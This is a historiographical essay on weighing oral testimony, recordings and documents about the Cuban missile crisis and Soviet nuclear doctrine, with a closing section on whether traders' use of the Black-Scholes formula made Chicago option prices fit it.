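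The documents limit what people can claim. One was McNamara's notes of a meeting on 21 October 1962, at which the general in charge of tactical air forces admitted that an air strike would probably miss some of the missiles. A hawk who remembered the strike as certain to succeed would have to reconcile that memory with the notes.

The participants argue rather than read out papers, and some have walked out, according to UNH Magazine. Scholars question them, and former colleagues and opponents correct them. The organisers then publish an edited transcript with commentary. The meetings can also lead participants to share more documents. At Havana in 1992, the Cuban leader Fidel Castro was due to speak only at the opening and close, but he stayed for all four days after reading 85 pages of letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He then produced a long letter that Khrushchev had sent him after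 the crisis.

When documents are circulated beforehand, a participant may sincerely "remember" what a memo says because he has just read it, so his agreement with it adds little evidence. His testimony is more useful when it goes beyond the briefing papers and is later confirmed by a document he could not have seen.

### From Florida to Havana

Kennedy's advisers met in the Florida Keys in March 1987 to discuss the Cuban missile crisis. Three Soviet guests joined a second meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that October. Soviet officials and a Cuban delegation took part in a third in Moscow in January 1989, which was followed by a smaller meeting in Antigua in 1991 and one in Havana in January 1992. Soviet participants had several reasons to begin talking. Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, mentions reports that Mikhail Gorbachev had asked for a briefing on the crisis and that the Soviet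 archives on it had turned out to be incomplete.

The Moscow meeting produced the clearest success. Kennedy's administration had always denied trading American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington in 1962, relied on his own still-secret cables to say that the president's brother Robert Kennedy had explicitly offered him the trade on 27 October. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, then admitted that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the deal when he edited Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) for publication after its author's death. Dobrynin's cable became public in 1994 and confirmed his account.

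Dobrynin had his cables to draw on as well as his memory. Sorensen's admission shows the value of critical oral history better, because he had kept the secret for twenty years and revealed it when Dobrynin, who had taken part in the conversation, contradicted the book in his presence.

Other testimony remains unconfirmed. At the Florida meeting Bundy read out a letter from Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state. Rusk wrote that on 27 October the president had arranged a fallback plan, in which the head of the United Nations would publicly propose the missile trade. Rusk said that only he and Kennedy had known of the plan, and that Khrushchev's acceptance the next morning made it unnecessary. Zelikow and the historian Ernest May have doubted the story. Kennedy was dead and the plan was never carried out, so there was little evidence that could settle the matter.

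### General Gribkov's claim

At Havana, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, said that the Soviet force in Cuba had also had short-range nuclear weapons to use against invading troops. McNamara interrupted the translator to make sure he had heard correctly. Gribkov added that the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, was authorized to use them against an American invasion without further orders from Moscow. If so, the invasion that some of Kennedy's advisers wanted could have started a nuclear war that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered.

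Later documents supported the first claim and undermined the second. The deployment plans included even more short-range nuclear weapons than Gribkov had described. But in September 1962 the General Staff drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use them only if he lost contact with Moscow, and the Soviet defence minister never signed it. During the crisis Moscow told Pliyev not to use nuclear weapons without its direct permission.

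Gribkov later said that Khrushchev had given Pliyev the authority orally that summer. Historians can't rule this out, because a spoken instruction may leave no record, but the October orders would have overridden it. A staff officer who had seen the draft might also have remembered it thirty years later as an order. Either way, Gribkov's account to the conference was wrong about the days of the crisis, although he was well placed to know.

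### Robert Kennedy and the tapes

President Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings during the crisis, and the government released the tapes in the 1990s. They are an unusually good check on the memoirs that shaped the crisis's reputation. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, listened to all the recorded meetings repeatedly over two years. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, he describes where *Thirteen Days* departs from the tapes.

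| What Robert Kennedy wrote or implied | What Stern found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| He was one of the leading doves | He argued for invasion on the first day, and on the thirteenth he still wanted to take Cuba back by force | Reversal of his own position |
| He and Sorensen found the way out, which was to answer Khrushchev's first offer and ignore his second, which demanded the trade | The president doubted that this would work and insisted on the trade | Credit given to the wrong person |
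| The United States made no deal over Turkey | He had promised the trade in secret | Deliberate omission |
| Many meetings took place without the president | The president missed meetings only during short trips on 17 and 20 October | Mistake of fact |

Only the last of these looks like an ordinary failure of memory. Sorensen cut the trade from the manuscript. The president himself had begun the cover story within hours of the settlement, when he telephoned three former presidents and told them that Khrushchev had dropped the demand. Robert Kennedy also had a reason to make his own role look better. By one account, when Kenneth O'Donnell, one of the president's aides, read the draft and remarked that he had thought John Kennedy was president during the crisis, Robert replied, "He's not running, and I am." This story also rests on memory, but Stern checked it with the two surviving witnesses,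 whose accounts agreed.

The historian Matthew Hayes argues in Robert Kennedy's defence that Kennedy was testing every option and hedged his early remarks about invasion. Stern replies that in the same meeting Kennedy suggested staging an incident to justify an attack: "sink the Maine again or something". The *Maine* was an American battleship whose explosion in Havana harbour in 1898 helped to start a war with Spain. Stern finds the same attitude throughout the crisis and into November, when Robert persuaded his brother to drop a promise not to invade Cuba. This pattern suggests that Robert was not just playing devil's advocate.

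Tapes have limits as well. Kennedy did not record the short evening meeting on 27 October at which seven advisers accepted the trade, and nobody knows whether he forgot to switch on the machine or chose not to. He knew he was being recorded, but most of the others didn't. Transcribers can mishear, and the first published transcripts, in 1997, contained many errors. Stern's notes to History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, According to Harvard* list four published versions by the same editors, who did not mark their corrections.

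Written records can mislead too. On 30 October Robert Kennedy wrote Rusk a memorandum about his conversation with Dobrynin three days earlier. It mentioned the trade, but somebody, possibly Kennedy himself, crossed the passage out in pencil. A historian who found only a copy without that passage would have had a contemporary official document supporting the false account.

### Kramer's objection

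In 1990 Mark Kramer, a specialist on Soviet foreign policy, published a letter in *International Security* titled "Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis: Should We Swallow Oral History?" He was answering an article in which Blight, Welch and their colleague Bruce Allyn had used Soviet testimony to revise the history of the crisis. Kramer objected that much of this testimony was hearsay, and that no one could check it while the Soviet archives were closed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship* later argued similarly that the Soviet side of the conferences rested largely on uncorroborated memories of veterans and their children.

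The children were Khrushchev's son Sergei and Sergo Mikoyan, whose father was Khrushchev's deputy. Fyodor Burlatsky, another regular guest, had written speeches for Khrushchev. Such people may know a great deal about a leader's moods but little about orders to a missile battery. In the television interview *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Fyoder Burlatsky, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), Burlatsky doubted that the Soviet military had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba on 27 October, because Khrushchev had ordered his forces not to provoke the Americans and a general would hardly disobey. He was right about Khrushchev's wishes, but a Soviet battery had shot the plane down on the orders of officers in Cuba.

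In their reply, Allyn, Blight and Welch accepted that memory is fallible and that documents would have to settle the disputed points, but not that historians should disregard the testimony until the archives opened. Writers sympathetic to the method, in a passage Gould reprints, go a little further and admit that "on several occasions faulty memories have sent scholars on wild goose chases". The dispute resumed over Gribkov. Kramer argued in 1993 that Pliyev had no authority to use nuclear weapons on his own, and the documents largely support him. His opponents could still argue that there was a danger, because Soviet short-range weapons had no locks that Moscow could control, so an order not to fire them might not have held once American troops were landing.

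Kramer was right about how much weight to give such testimony, and the organisers were right that it is worth collecting. Few Western historians had suspected that there were short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba until Gribkov spoke, and his claim gave them a reason to look for the deployment plans. But when a claim is useful mainly as a lead, historians should check it before putting it in a textbook.

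### When participants know the theory

Participants may also remember their decisions in terms of strategic theory they learned afterwards. After 1962 the missile crisis became a standard example in books on deterrence and crisis management, and many participants read those books or wrote their own. An official who had simply been frightened in 1962 might say in 1987 that he had been signalling resolve, and believe it. The theorists had also learned about the crisis partly from *Thirteen Days*, which left out the missile trade and so made firmness look more effective than it had been. An official who used the theory to explain his own conduct might therefore be repeating a colleague's cover story.

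Historians can sometimes check later recollections against the tapes. At the Florida meeting, McNamara said that the missiles in Cuba had made no difference to the strategic balance. The tapes show that this wasn't just hindsight. On the first day of the crisis, he told the president's advisers that, in his own view, the missiles changed the balance "not at all", although the Joint Chiefs disagreed. He had therefore reached this view nearly a year before assured destruction became the main argument in his missile plans. But it didn't decide what he recommended. He still wanted the missiles out, and he called them mainly a domestic political problem.

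No such tapes exist for the Berlin crisis of 1961. Blight and the political scientist Joseph Nye applied the same method to it in a series of meetings at Harvard from September 1988 to January 1990. At the meeting on 22 November 1988, Thomas Schelling and Alan Ferguson, an economist who had worked with him at RAND, described the war games they had designed in the summer of 1961, soon after Schelling wrote his paper on nuclear strategy in Berlin. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon spent a weekend at Camp David in two teams, one of them playing the Soviet Union. After each round the organisers told both teams what their combined decisions had led to.

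Both men remembered that they could hardly keep the crisis going, even when they invented accidents and misunderstandings. Ferguson concluded that deterrence worked very well in the game, but the others questioned this. Ash Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, suggested that the teams' toughest moves took longest to unfold, so each team saw its opponent's milder moves first and thought the opponent conciliatory. Welch pointed out that Soviet veterans described Berlin as a diplomatic game in which Khrushchev never thought he was risking nuclear war. Schelling conceded that no one could know whether real Soviet leaders would have played as the Americans did. Ferguson's memory that no fight broke out is credible, but his explanation for it is a theory, and others in the room had different ones.

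Asked whether he had briefed anyone on the lessons of the games, Schelling said he had led the discussion after each game but never briefed anybody beyond that. He thought many of the players were close to McNamara and that the games had "undoubtedly" come up in conversation with him. He also described his paper on risk-taking in Europe, which officials copied about a thousand times, as "something like a McNamara Bible". He said much of it appeared in McNamara's 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, especially the argument for central control of nuclear weapons. He said what came out of the games "somehow" reached the State Department and, he thought, the White House.

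Schelling can be less certain about his influence than about what he did himself. He would know whether he gave a briefing. He might well know that his paper circulated widely, and the Pentagon's files could confirm it. But he was only inferring that it shaped the speech, which had other possible sources. William Kaufmann helped to draft it, and Acheson had pressed for control of nuclear weapons before Schelling wrote about Berlin. A historian could look for an argument that appears in both the speech and Schelling's paper but not in Kaufmann's earlier work.

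One of Schelling's recollections deserves more weight because it counts against his own ideas, and someone who was only defending his reputation would be unlikely to volunteer it. His Berlin paper had proposed using a few nuclear explosions to send Soviet leaders a message. But he said the most dramatic lesson of the games was how overconfident each team had been that the other would understand its signals. The teams missed many of these signals, even though everyone was American.

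The published project includes a strategist's account of his influence but no equally full account from the officials he was supposed to have influenced. The Harvard group met Bundy, who passed Schelling's paper to Kennedy, and Martin Hillenbrand, who ran the State Department's German desk and had played in the games. The two officials could have said what became of the paper and the games. But in the second part of her study, Gould reports that the transcripts of their sessions were unavailable for security reasons, so she relied on her notes, their memoirs and earlier interviews.

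Carl Kaysen had worked on a plan for a limited nuclear first strike during the Berlin crisis. In Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (1986), he says that he and his colleague Henry Rowen never urged the government to adopt it. In a separate interview, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; At the Brink* (1986), Sorensen remembers reacting emotionally to the same proposal. Both accounts may be accurate, since Kaysen could have drawn up the option without recommending it and still horrified a colleague. The 1961 papers are better evidence of what Kaysen proposed, but Sorensen's memory is better evidence of how it sounded in the White House.

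### How much weight a recollection deserves

The figures below are rough illustrations for the different kinds of recollection. As before, they start from a 0.3 probability that a model influenced a decision.

| Recollection | Chance of it if influence | Chance if no influence | Probability of influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official explains the decision decades later in the model's vocabulary | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
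| The strategist says his work reached the decision-makers and mattered | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| An official, unprompted, names an option that he dropped because of the model | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| The same, and a document that he had not seen supports him | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

An investigator should give the most weight to a witness's account of what he did, saw or heard himself, and much less to his account of what someone else was thinking. She should mark words such as "undoubtedly" and "must have", because they usually signal an inference. She should also ask what the witness gains from his account, and give extra weight to admissions like Sorensen's.

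The date of a recollection also matters. Hillenbrand gave an interview about Berlin in 1964, two years before Schelling published *Arms and Influence*, his best-known book on using threats of force to bargain, so he could not have borrowed the book's language, as someone interviewed in 1988 might have. When one person has given several accounts, the investigator should start with the earliest and be suspicious of later additions unless a new document prompted them.

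She should also record what each witness remembers before giving him the briefing papers, something the conferences on the Cuban missile crisis did not do systematically. Then she can tell which memories date from 1962 and which come from the papers.

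## Post-Soviet interviews: did Moscow accept Western deterrence theory?

Deterrence theory describes two rivals, so a claim that it shaped the nuclear standoff is partly a claim about Moscow. Soviet leaders could have grown cautious just because they faced the same weapons. If American theory influenced them, we would expect them to have also adopted its less obvious conclusions, such as the limit on how many warheads are useful. We would also expect them to have reached these conclusions after Americans did, not earlier on their own.

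The comparison is imperfect because Soviet planners followed American debates through newspapers and spies. But they had their own ideology and computer models, and no reason to please American professors.

### Pipes against Garthoff

In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strategy. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel, which set out its case in the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976). According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which is sympathetic to the panel, one of Team B's main criticisms was that the CIA was mirror-imaging, or assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans.

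Pipes took the argument to the public in 1977 with *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War*, published in Commentary. The article opens with an interview in which a journalist asked Paul Warnke, President Carter's new arms control chief, about signs that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Warnke replied that Americans should educate the Soviets about what nuclear weapons could really do. Pipes thought Soviet generals understood the American theory and had rejected it. He argued that they believed the better prepared country could win a nuclear war and survive as a society.

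Raymond Garthoff, a former member of the American delegation to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), disagreed in a 1978 article in *International Security*, arguing that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence by the late 1960s. His evidence included a restricted journal of the Soviet General Staff and a Soviet statement at the opening of the talks in 1969 that starting a nuclear war would amount to suicide.

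Reading more of these texts could not have settled the dispute, because each kind was about as likely to appear if Pipes was right as if Garthoff was. An army trains its officers to win, so its manuals discuss victory whether or not its leaders expect anyone to survive. Diplomats at arms talks will call nuclear war suicidal whatever the generals think. Ideology also distorted the texts. Milne explains that Marxist-Leninist doctrine held that socialism would defeat capitalism even in a nuclear war, so Soviet authors took a political risk if they denied it. When the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov said in 1954 that a new world war would mean the end of civilization, his colleagues made him retract the statement.

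### How the BDM study worked

The end of the Cold War allowed researchers to interview Soviet planners. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, sponsored a study by the defence contractor BDM Federal, which produced the two-volume *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). The National Security Archive published the volumes in 2009. John Hines, who had trained as a Soviet specialist in the United States Army, led the study and conducted the main interviews in Russian between 1989 and 1994. His doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), uses the same material, so the two works are one body of evidence.

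The volume contains testimony from 22 Soviet officers, analysts and defence industry officials, and from seven Americans, including the former defense secretaries Harold Brown and James Schlesinger. The records vary in quality, from transcripts of tapes to accounts based on notes and summaries that the interviewer wrote from memory shortly afterwards. Many Soviet witnesses disliked tape recorders, especially in 1989 and 1990, when several doubted that the Cold War was over. When a question made them too uncomfortable, the interviewer rephrased it or made a bold statement to provoke an answer. He tried to question people away from their colleagues, but did not always manage it.

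Marshall was not entirely satisfied with the report. In his covering memo, published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), he noted that Hines had left BDM before finishing it.

### Brezhnev and the button

The most important witness was General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its secret three-volume work on strategy. He told Hines and colleagues about a 1972 exercise that simulated an American first strike. According to the staff's computer models, 80 million Soviet citizens would die, the country would lose 85% of its industry and the armed forces would shrink to a thousandth of their strength. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. His hand trembled, and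 he asked the defence minister several times whether this was really an exercise.

Danilevich, who had written the summary of the results, said that his superiors on the staff then withheld it because they thought it would damage morale too much. In later studies, analysts inserted coefficients that lowered the estimated destruction, for example by assuming that some warheads would miss or fail to explode. Brezhnev and his colleagues never took part in such an exercise again. "They never really asked what we were doing," Danilevich said. When the Soviet Union resumed its build-up in the mid-1970s, nobody deciding on the weapons considered what would happen if the two sides used them.

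Soviet calculations were enough to frighten the leaders without American theory, but their fear did not lead them to change the strategy. Danilevich's account is broadly credible. He had already described Brezhnev trembling during exercises when Hines interviewed him in 1990, and he gained nothing by admitting that his staff doctored its models.

He was less consistent about when the General Staff stopped believing in survival, which was what Pipes and Garthoff had argued about. In September 1992 he said that it had believed survival was possible until the beginning of the 1980s. That December he said that by the 1970s it had concluded there was "no chance in hell". Both statements come from tapes. Both could be true if the officers who ran the models knew there was no chance while official plans still assumed there was, but he did not say so.

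### Accepting a fact and accepting a theory

A government can recognise that its rival could destroy it without thinking that this is a good thing. Under the theory of mutual assured destruction, each side should leave its own cities undefended and avoid threatening the other's retaliatory forces.

The witnesses mostly accepted that each side deterred the other. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that even conservative generals had concluded by the early 1970s that nuclear weapons had no real military use. He said that once there was a balance, deterrence was "true of both sides". But he was speaking during the 1991 Gulf War, while advising Mikhail Gorbachev, whose policy rested on the same view. Danilevich flatly denied that the General Staff had ever concluded that nuclear weapons had no real military use. He said it had decided only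 that nobody could use them on the scale it had once planned.

Hines asked Danilevich whether the Soviet Union had accepted mutual assured destruction. Danilevich answered that each side could inflict unacceptable damage on the other, but called this a theoretical conclusion. He said real war brought surprises, as when Hannibal defeated larger Roman armies. Fear of the unexpected, he said, kept the Soviet Union modernising its weapons. When Hines asked what period this thinking belonged to, Danilevich said Gorbachev's.

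Danilevich called McNamara's calculation of how much nuclear force was enough "very reasonable" and added that both countries had gone far beyond it. The Soviet Union did so partly because Lenin had taught that it must have every weapon its opponents had. Danilevich knew one of the theory's main arguments and thought it sound, at least in hindsight, but the staff he served on for decades had planned as if it were false.

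General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that the military had not based its force-building calculations on deterrence. It had planned to launch its missiles after detecting an American attack but before the warheads landed. He also said that destroying 40–45% of the American economy would count as unacceptable damage, which closely resembles McNamara's 1963 yardstick of half of Soviet industry. Soviet planners may have copied the idea of a percentage, or they may have needed some number to decide when to stop building forces, as McNamara did.

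### Disagreements among the witnesses

The witnesses disagreed about preemption, which means striking first because the enemy seems about to strike. They also disagreed about limited nuclear strikes, which Schlesinger had promoted in the 1970s as a way to avoid all-out war.

| Witness and position | Preemption | Limited nuclear strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Danilevich, adviser on doctrine to the General Staff | Planned, then dropped around 1979–82 | The General Staff developed options from about 1978 |
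| Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff | Not technically possible until very recently | Technology ruled them out before the 1970s |
| Batenin, aide to Akhromeev | Nuclear, if NATO was seen preparing to launch | Very difficult, and the chief of staff before Akhromeev opposed them |
| Korobushin, Strategic Rocket Forces | No one on the Soviet side could have started a first strike | Never planned, exercised or studied |
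| Surikov, missile research institute | The basic Soviet posture | Not discussed |

Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles for over 30 years, told Hines and colleagues that informed Soviet leaders preferred preemption because they did not trust their systems to work after an American attack. General Gelii Batenin said that the staff listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and expected to recognise a real order. Neither man described a country that felt safe because its forces could survive an attack. Danilevich said much the same about the 1960s, when missiles took hours to fuel and arm, and a side that waited would probably lose them. Retaliation became a serious option after the Soviet Union built missiles that could stand fuelled in silos, and launching on warning became possible only after warning systems improved. These changes closely followed changes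 in hardware, and planners would have had good reason to make them even without any theory.

Korobushin and Danilevich disagreed more sharply about limited strikes. Korobushin said that there had been no exercises for them, and that he knew this because he had taken part in all the nuclear exercises. Danilevich said that there had been, and that he had attended all the strategic exercises of those years. When Hines asked Danilevich about the contradiction in 1994, he said that the General Staff had kept the work from the rocket forces, and described an option for firing six missiles at Europe and two at the United States. But in December 1992 he had said that there were no plans for selective strikes, and that he could not remember an exercise that aimed at American territory. His 1992 account deserves more weight.

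### What the documents add

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, draws on detailed technical notes kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party department that oversaw the defence industry. The notes are now at the Hoover Institution in California. In the late 1970s, many Americans feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. Podvig concluded from Kataev's data that the new Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to do this, and that the Soviet programme had put much of its effort into protecting its own silos.

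This agrees with what most witnesses said about their fear of an American first strike. It fits less well with Danilevich's statement that, from the mid-1970s, a preemptive strike would have aimed mainly at military targets, including all American missiles. The staff may have planned for more than the weapons could do. Kataev is not a fully independent check, since he was one of the witnesses and sat in on Korobushin's interview, which took place in his office. But he wrote his notes at the time, so hindsight could not have affected the missile data in them.

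Milne's work on both governments makes the Soviet record look less unusual. She finds that neither superpower reached a settled consensus that mutual vulnerability would last, and that both kept trying to escape it. In the United States, Presidents Nixon and Carter approved plans for fighting limited or prolonged nuclear wars, and President Reagan promoted a missile shield. It therefore makes little sense to say that Moscow failed to learn deterrence theory from Washington, which hadn't fully accepted it either. Surikov similarly told Hines that the United States planned to strike first in a crisis, and that if Hines denied it he was either ignorant or lying. Burr and Savranskaya published parts of the American war plans of the early 1960s, which did include an option to attack on unequivocal warning of a Soviet strike.

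Milne's chapter on Soviet views relies partly on the BDM interviews, including those with Danilevich, so her agreement with them should not count as independent evidence. Researchers have far fewer Soviet planning documents than American ones.

The witnesses also left it unclear who drove the build-up. Hines and colleagues concluded that the defence industry pushed more missiles on the armed forces than the generals wanted. Marshall doubted this, and Danilevich said that the General Staff had the decisive voice on weapons policy, although he also described ministers favouring particular designers. If industry did drive the build-up, the size of the Soviet force is weak evidence of what anyone in Moscow thought of deterrence.

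### How far to trust the interviews

Danilevich accounts for about a third of the pages of testimony, and the analyst Vitalii Tsygichko for another seventh. Tsygichko worked under Danilevich's guidance in the 1970s and first told Hines about Danilevich's reputation, so their agreement on a point may not be independent confirmation of it.

Hindsight affected all the testimony. By 1992 the witnesses had lived through the Chernobyl disaster, Gorbachev's reforms and the collapse of their state, all of which made nuclear war look more pointless than it might have in 1970. Old rivalries affected the testimony too. Danilevich dismissed the KGB as incompetent in military matters, and another general complained that when an industry man became defence minister, the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy". Surikov said that his design for an automatic launch system was killed on Korobushin's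 advice, but Korobushin had told Hines that the system existed.

The most serious problem with using the interviews as evidence of influence is that the interviewer introduced the vocabulary. In December 1992 Hines explained to Danilevich what deterrence was, said that certain Soviet systems had in effect produced it, and asked how far Soviet leaders had understood this. Danilevich replied, "You are right." This answer can't show that he had used the concept in 1975. His less guided remarks suggest that he had not. Three months earlier he had said that the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons for military missions, and that "deterrence" was a term politicians invented later. The translation adds to the uncertainty, because the Russian word that Hines rendered as deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, means something closer to holding back.

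According to the record of his 1990 interview, Danilevich called McNamara's ideas "concrete" and clearly believed Soviet strategists had borrowed from them in the 1960s. This is the strongest statement in favour of Western influence, but the record is a paraphrase from notes, and the claim about borrowing is Hines's interpretation of what Danilevich thought.

### Imported or independent?

The Soviets could work out without American theory that nuclear war would be a disaster. Malenkov said so nearly a decade before McNamara adopted assured destruction. A Soviet speaker in WGBH's *Nuclear Weapons and Warfare* recalled Marshal Georgy Zhukov saying at the end of the 1950s that nuclear weapons endangered the attacker as much as the victim. If, for example, Soviet leaders would come to dread nuclear war with probability 0.95 if American theory influenced them and 0.9 if it did not, learning that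 they dreaded it would raise the probability of influence only from 0.3 to 0.31.

Missile defence is a better test because the American argument against it is so counterintuitive. When McNamara put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected the idea of limiting weapons that save lives. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that restricted each side to two defensive sites. The political scientist Emanuel Adler has argued that American ideas about arms control spread to Moscow, and the sequence fits his view. But Burr and Savranskaya report that Brezhnev relied heavily on Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, who opposed large investments in missile defence. Keldysh may have accepted the American argument, or he may have doubted that the interceptors would work. If Soviet leaders distrusted their own defences and feared American ones, they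 would also have had a good reason to limit both.

Limited strikes are a clearer case of influence, though an indirect one. Danilevich said that the General Staff first treated Schlesinger's ideas as provocations, then "began to accept the American point of view". Its exercises nearly always began with a limited American strike and dealt with how to respond. If so, American theory changed American plans, which then changed Soviet plans, whether or not the Soviets found the theory convincing. In a chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Garthoff complained that American estimates had almost never included the possibility that Soviet strategy might be partly a reaction to American policy.

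Burr and Savranskaya conclude that the interviews count against Pipes. They are right about the leaders' fear of nuclear war, but Pipes was closer to the truth than Garthoff on whether Moscow had adopted the American theory of deterrence. Until the 1980s the General Staff sought superiority and planned to destroy its enemy if war came. Danilevich remembered his colleagues describing this as a policy of deterrence with a strategy of "overwhelming destruction".

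## Does behaviour move toward the model? Tests from option pricing to nuclear strategy

An investigator can also measure whether officials' behaviour came to resemble the model, setting aside what they read, wrote or remember. In this convergence test, she works out what people would do if they followed the model, and measures how far their behaviour was from that before they knew about the model. She then traces how they came to use it, measures the gap again, and asks whether the gap closed because of that use. The last question is the hardest, because behaviour can move toward a model for many other reasons.

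The best-known example is a Chicago options exchange whose traders adopted a new pricing formula. MacKenzie and Millo (2003) studied it in *Constructing a market, performing theory*. The case was well suited to testing the model's influence because the formula predicts a number and the exchange kept records of actual prices.

### What the formula predicts

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, up to a set date. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $80 when the option expires, and a trader can borrow money without interest. A call with a strike price of $100 will pay her either $20 or nothing. She can get the same result by borrowing $40, buying half a share for $50 and repaying the loan when the option expires. That takes $10 of her own money, so the option should also cost $10. If it sold for $14, she could sell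 it, buy the half share in the same way and keep $4 whatever happened to the share price.

The calculation uses the size of the share's possible swings but not the probability that it will rise. If the share could end at $140 or $60, the same reasoning would give an option price of $20.

Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton extended this argument to shares whose prices move continuously and a trader who constantly adjusts how many she holds. The Black-Scholes formula, published in 1973, calculates an option's price from five inputs: the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate on safe loans, and the share's volatility, which measures how much its price fluctuates. The derivation assumes that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow freely, and that share prices follow a random walk in which very large jumps are extremely rare.

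Traders can look up every input except volatility, which they have to estimate. They can also run the formula backwards, entering an option's market price and solving for the volatility that would justify it, called the implied volatility. Volatility is a property of the share, so every option on the same share with the same expiry date should give the same figure. The formula therefore predicts that a plot of implied volatility against strike price will be a flat line.

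Suppose a share trades at $100, its options have three months left, and the interest rate is zero. A call with a strike price of $100 that sells for $3.99 has an implied volatility of 20%. At that volatility, a call with a strike price of $110 should cost $0.95. If it sells for $1.53 instead, its implied volatility is 24%. A trader who trusts the formula will sell the $110 call and buy the $100 one, a practice called spreading. If enough traders do this, the two implied volatilities converge.

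### Three phases in Chicago

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, who worked for an investment bank, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for that day. In New Left Review, MacKenzie and Bamford quote his recollection that call options traded at 30–40% above the model's prices. He rang Scholes in a panic and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked the figures and said they were right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options.

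Early tests also found large gaps between the model and market prices. MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation and its Worlds* that Black and Scholes compared their formula with a broker's records from the older, informal options market in New York. The fit was only approximate, and sellers generally got favourable prices. Scholes's student Dan Galai then found that prices on the new Chicago exchange initially fitted the formula worse than New York prices had.

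By the second half of the 1970s, the gap in Chicago had become economically insignificant. Meanwhile, Black had begun to sell traders sheets of theoretical prices. Some traders quoted his prices directly, and his instructions explained how to find and spread pairs of options with different implied volatilities. At O'Connor and Associates, a trading firm founded in 1977, a manager would tell the morning meeting whether the firm needed to buy more volatility or had bought too much.

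The financial economist Mark Rubinstein tested how well the model fit market prices, using the exchange's own records of trades in the 30 most active classes of option between August 1976 and August 1978. He still had to decide what counted as the price. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, gives the example of a Polaroid option that traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while Polaroid's shares stayed at $37.50. That range is about 7% of the middle price, so a single trade could not have shown whether the formula was accurate to within a few percent. Rubinstein averaged prices and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when other pressures distorted them. The model broadly fit the prices, and the fit was even better for options on stock market indices, which exchanges introduced in the early 1980s.

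This phase ended on 19 October 1987, when the American stock market crashed and the price of S&P 500 futures fell by 29%. Under the formula's assumptions, the probability of such a fall was about 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>. Afterwards, options that protect against a collapse became expensive relative to the formula's prices, so the line of implied volatilities was no longer flat. This "skew" has persisted.

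### Did using the formula make it true?

MacKenzie distinguishes several ways economic theory can be performative, meaning that it does something to the economy as well as describing it. Generic performativity means only that people in the market use the theory. Effective performativity means that using it changes what happens, which is close to the counterfactual definition of influence. Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that using the theory makes the world more like the theory, and counterperformativity means that using it makes the world less like the theory.

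A theory can be in use without having any effect. MacKenzie mentions a critical account of the American government's radio frequency auctions, in which Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah suggest that the celebrated use of game theory may have made little difference to the outcome.

The evidence for a Barnesian effect in Chicago is unusually specific. Spreading eliminated differences in implied volatility between options on the same share, which were the differences Rubinstein was testing for. The formula also helped make its assumption that traders can borrow freely more realistic. Federal rules limited how much traders could borrow to buy shares, but regulators let the exchange's professional traders hedge entirely with borrowed money if their holdings stayed close to the proportions the theory recommended.

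Competition is an obvious rival explanation. Before 1973, brokers sold options informally, often to laypeople who had no easy way to compare prices. The new exchange standardised the contracts and let professionals compete to sell them, which would have lowered prices even without the formula. Because the exchange opened just as the formula appeared, the general fall in prices is weak evidence of the formula's influence. The flat line of implied volatilities is better evidence, because competition alone gives traders less reason to equalise them. But nobody can compare Chicago with a similar exchange whose traders lacked the formula, and the informal New York market soon dwindled.

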